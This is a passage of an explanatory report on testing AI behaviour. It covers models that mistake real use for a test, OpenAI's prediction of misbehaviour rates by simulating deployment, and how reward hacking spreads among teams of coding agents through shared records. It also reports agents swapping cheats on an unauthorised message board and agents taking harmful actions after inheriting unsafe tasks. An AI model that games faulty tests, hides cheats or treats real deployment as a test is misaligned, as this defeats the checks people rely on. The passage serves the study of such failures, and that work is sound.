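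Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Mythos 5 made the same mistake in the AISI incident, based on poor evidence. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the developer was real, the model often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a simulation, although many human programmers keep such files.

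Misbehaviour in an obvious simulation still matters. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models mention being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. If a model took a forbidden action in half of those cases and never in other cases, it would take it in about 0.4% of real runs.

### Tests built from real conversations

A more direct way to make tests realistic is to take them from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this.

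1. Collect recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off just before a reply by the current model.
3. Have the new model write that reply instead.
4. Count how often the new replies show each undesired behaviour.
5. After the release, count the same behaviours in real conversations and compare.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions of how often 20 undesired behaviours would occur. It also made predictions for earlier releases in the GPT-5 series after the fact. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred ten times in 100,000 messages might have been predicted to occur 15 times or about 7 times. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

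Many behaviours hardly change from one release to the next, so their old rates are good forecasts. OpenAI therefore looked separately at behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. For these, the method was better than both the old rates and the company's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time.

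The simulated conversations also looked much more like real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so as a judge in the guessing game it would do no better than chance. It labelled almost 100% of the examples from traditional tests such as SWE-Bench as tests, so it could distinguish these examples from real conversations about 97% of the time. The total variation distance between traditional tests and real use is therefore at least 94 percentage points, and adding it to a test result gives a limit too high to be useful.

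### Where the predictions go wrong

OpenAI separates two sources of prediction error, the simulated environment and changes in users' queries, which are the two parts of the trajectory distribution that can differ between tests and use. To measure error from the simulated environment, it replays a model's real conversations with the same model, so any difference in failure rates must come from the simulation or from chance. To measure the effect of changed queries, it compares predictions based on conversations from before the release with predictions based on conversations from after it. The simulated environment caused much of the error, including most of the largest errors. OpenAI considers this good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next.

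The environment is harder to simulate for agents, whose actions can change files or websites. OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees' sessions with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave in that role. A second language model simulated the agent's tools, using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of earlier tool responses. Another program, used to tell simulated sessions from real ones, mistook the simulated ones for real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 11.6% for a simulator without these resources.

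Changes in the queries are a more fundamental problem, because some of them happen only after people have used the new model. Users may respond to it in ways that the old conversations do not contain, just as pedestrians may respond differently to a car with new software. The method also regenerates only one reply, so everything before that reply comes from a conversation with the old model. If the new model becomes less careful after several of its own replies, the test would not detect it. However, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that simulating several replies in a row did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

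OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To estimate the frequency of rarer behaviours, a developer could combine the two approaches by sampling many replies to each real query and extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities. The forecast would then be based on realistic queries, but it would still depend on the shape of the distribution's tail.

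Outside evaluators usually have no access to a company's private conversations. OpenAI therefore repeated its predictions with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset available to outside researchers. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the predictions were still accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's current methods. The method's record so far is encouraging but covers few releases. The 20 predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking share the same model, users and simulator, so one unexpected change could affect many of them. If four past releases and the next one were exchangeable, there would be only about an 80% chance that the next release's worst error would be no larger than the worst so far. A release that introduces a major new tool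 may not be exchangeable with the earlier ones.

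## Testing teams of AI agents that influence one another

Developers increasingly run AI agents in teams, where one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, one agent plans, another writes code and a third reviews it. Suppose a developer tests a coding agent and a reviewing agent separately, and each completes 299 independent runs without a failure. For each agent, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. These limits don't show that both agents fail on at most one task in 10,000, because multiplying them assumes that the agents fail independently.

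That conclusion can be wrong for two reasons. In the team, the reviewer reads the coder's work, which the separate tests did not include, so the reviewer's 1% limit may no longer apply. Even if both limits still hold, the agents may fail on the same tasks, especially if they run on the same model.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how agents influence one another, with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and report a task they could not complete. An agent that made its code pass the faulty test anyway was cheating by exploiting a flaw in an automated check, which researchers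 call reward hacking.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted. In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated even though the record was empty. A follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained how acceptance worked. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it.

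Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat.

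### Which comparisons are causal

The figures of 94% and 4% appear to come from live teams, where the agents' behaviour determined whether the record contained a cheat. Teammates also worked on the same problem. If some problems make cheating easier, teams given those problems will more often have a cheat in the record, and more of their agents will cheat, even if no agent reads the record. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding.

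In other experiments, Vaid controlled what the record contained, so a difference in cheating must be due to the record or to chance. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when shown no cheat and 86% when shown one. With gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. The labels also had an effect, as adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

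Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time.

This last comparison is not causal, because Vaid assigned only the planted agents' behaviour, not that of the other neighbours. Agents in later rounds had more cheating neighbours, but they had also seen more honest neighbours fail. In another experiment, where agents saw no one cheat, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that separating influence from such other causes generally requires strong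 assumptions.

Vaid assigned warnings and connections within the networks. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Cheating reached 34% with random connections and 26% when neighbours were also connected to one another, but there were too few networks to rule out chance.

The same difficulty arises with real incidents. In 2026, OpenAI agents exchanged ways of cheating on an unauthorised message board. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The later behaviour of the agents that found it therefore cannot show how much the board influenced them.

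### When two agents fail on the same tasks

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail together. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and a program checked the results. The first agent always used mistral-small-24b, and the second used one of three models, for 6,000 missions each.

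| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39% | 37% | 36% | 90% | 784 |
| ministral-8b, same vendor | 39% | 51% | 38% | 74% | 131 |
| gemma-3-12b-it, another vendor | 38% | 37% | 33% | 79% | 107 |

The overlap is the share of missions in which both agents failed, among those in which at least one did. For two copies of the same model, it was 2,177 of 2,418 missions, or 90%. Both copies failed in 36% of all missions, compared with the 15% expected if their failures had been independent.

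The overlap is hard to compare between rows because it depends on how often each agent fails. Since ministral-8b failed much more often than its partner, its overlap could not have exceeded 77%. The odds ratio avoids this problem. It is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that the second fails when the first has succeeded, and it equals 1 if the failures are independent.

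By this measure, using a different model weakened the association significantly, but it remained very strong. Changing the vendor as well made no significant difference. The experiment included only one model of each kind, so it cannot show that vendors never matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

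Suppose two copies of a model each fail 2% of the time and have an overlap of 90%. Let b be the probability that both fail.

1. The probability that at least one fails is 2% + 2% − b, because adding the two rates counts joint failures twice.
2. The overlap is therefore b/(4% − b), which equals 0.9.
3. Solving for b gives 3.6%/1.9, or about 1.9%.

Adding the second copy as a backup lowers the failure probability only from 2% to 1.9%. If the copies failed independently, it would fall to 0.04%, so the true figure is about 47 times as high as it would be under independence.

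The agents in the experiment failed far more than 2% of the time, and the overlap may differ for better agents. If the odds ratio stayed at 784 instead, joint failure would be about 1.6%. A smaller test by Bhardwaj and colleagues had failure rates closer to 2%. When grok-4.5 was the first agent, it failed in 1.7% of 1,901 missions and the second agent failed in 5.9%. The second agent failed whenever the first did, so joint failure was also 1.7%, compared with 0.1% if the failures had been independent.

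The chance that both agents fail matters when the team needs only one of them to succeed, as when a reviewer should catch a coder's mistake. When both agents must succeed, overlap between their failures makes the team more reliable. If each agent fails in 2% of runs, the team fails in 4.0% of runs if the failures are independent, but in 2.1% with the 90% overlap.

### Influence and shared flaws

The handoff experiment mixes two sources of dependence. The second agent may fail because it received bad work from the first, or because both have the same weakness. To check for shared weaknesses, Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran teams whose agents never saw one another's output. Pairs of agents with the same model still had an overlap of about 83–85%, so agents can be dependent even when they don't exchange work.

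Separately written programs can share flaws too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 programs to the same specification, in three programming languages. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests. They were then run on a million further inputs, and at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 115 times. Many of the programs had made the same geometric mistake. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

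Shared flaws can also lie outside the models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) considers a panel of three reviewers that lets an unsafe action through if at least two miss the danger. When the reviewers shared no fault, this happened in about 1% of cases or fewer. A common-cause failure, in which the reviewers share a single fault such as a broken tool, raised the rate to between 82% and 99.6%.

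A tester can separate the two sources by giving the agents the same tasks under different conditions. If agents working in isolation fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, they have shared flaws or find the same tasks hard. If they fail more often when they can read one another's work, the increase is due to influence. The tester should also give some agents a correct piece of work and others a faulty one, as Vaid did with the record.

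Using different models can reduce shared flaws but does not prevent agents from influencing one another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cheat and showed their code to stronger models from other companies. After seeing ten of these submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents continue tasks that another model had begun unsafely. The agents took harmful actions in 40–95% of these tasks, compared with 0–5% of normal ones. Isolating agents prevents this influence but does not remove the flaws they share.

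### One team run as one trajectory

To obtain a valid limit for the team, the tester can treat one run of the whole team, including every agent's actions and messages, as one trajectory. The tester then defines failure for the team, for example as delivering code that cheats. If the tester draws a new task for each run and resets everything between runs, the product measure applies to the team runs, however the agents within a run depend on one another. Statisticians make the same assumption, which *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) calls partial interference, in experiments where people affect others in their own group but not in other groups.

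Between runs, the tester has to reset the infrastructure as well as the agents' memories. Wu and colleagues found that shared infrastructure can connect supposedly separate evaluation runs, so the tester should confirm that information cannot pass between them.

Counting each team run as one sample makes the sample much smaller. Putting an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence takes 299 team runs without a failure. With 256 agents in each team, that requires running 76,544 agents. Counting each agent separately would give a limit of 0.004%, but this would be valid only if the agents were independent.

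Vaid's networks show how wrong such a count can be. On a second programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, and the zero-failure formula for independent agents would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the cheating rate. Yet on the first problem, 30% of agents had cheated by the final round. The 3,055 agents all worked on one problem, so they are only one sample of how agents behave on a new problem.

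Proving that a backup works also takes many runs. A developer needs 149 clean runs of each agent alone to show that it fails on at most 2% of tasks. To show directly that the two agents fail together on at most 0.04% of tasks, the developer needs 7,488 clean team runs. But if joint failure occurs on 1.9% of tasks, it will appear about once in 53 runs, so even a short team test would probably expose the mistake.

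When whole-team runs are unavailable, a developer can measure how often smaller groups succeed together and calculate the lowest team reliability consistent with those results. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this with four copies of one model. All four succeeded in 53% of 717 missions, which directly supports a lower limit of about 50%. The calculation gave a lower limit of 25% from results for single agents and pairs alone, and adding groups of three raised it to 41%. The method assumes nothing about how failures are related, but the group results must come from the conditions the agents will meet in the team.

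### Larger and differently connected teams

A limit on risk estimated from whole-team runs applies only to the tested tasks, model versions and connections. Adding agents can invalidate it even if the existing agents do not change. Suppose each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of starting to cheat without being influenced by another agent. The chance that at least one agent does so is 0.4% in a team of four and 23% in a team of 256.

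Whether the cheat spreads depends on how many colleagues' submissions each agent reads. Hu and colleagues derive a condition for this.

1. Suppose a small share x of the submissions that pass the automated check are cheats, and each agent reads k passing submissions chosen at random.
2. The chance that one of them is a cheat is about kx.
3. An agent that sees one cheat produces a cheat of its own with probability θ, so new cheats make up about kxθ of all attempts.
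4. Agents that see no cheats produce passing work in a share u of attempts.
5. Cheats therefore make up about kθx/u of the next round's passing submissions.

The share of cheats grows if R = kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With θ = 10%, R takes these values:

| Submissions each agent reads | R if 80% of honest attempts pass | R if 20% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5 |

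Cheating would die out in a test on easy tasks with three submissions per agent, but it could spread if the same agents were given harder tasks or a larger shared record. The table assumes that θ stays the same, although an agent may be less likely to copy one cheat among ten submissions than one among three.

Group size can also change the outcome in less predictable ways. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied simulated agents that earned points by choosing the same word as a partner. For one pair of words, single agents based on a Llama model preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

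Other results carry over better between team sizes. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents. The same type of curve described how the majority influenced an agent at every size, and larger groups were at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as smaller ones. A developer can look for such a pattern by testing several sizes, but extending it to a larger team gives a forecast rather than a guarantee. If the teams in use vary in size and in how their agents are connected, the developer can draw both at random from those in use for each test run. The resulting limit on the failure rate applies to the average over that mix, so a rare type of team could still fail much more often.
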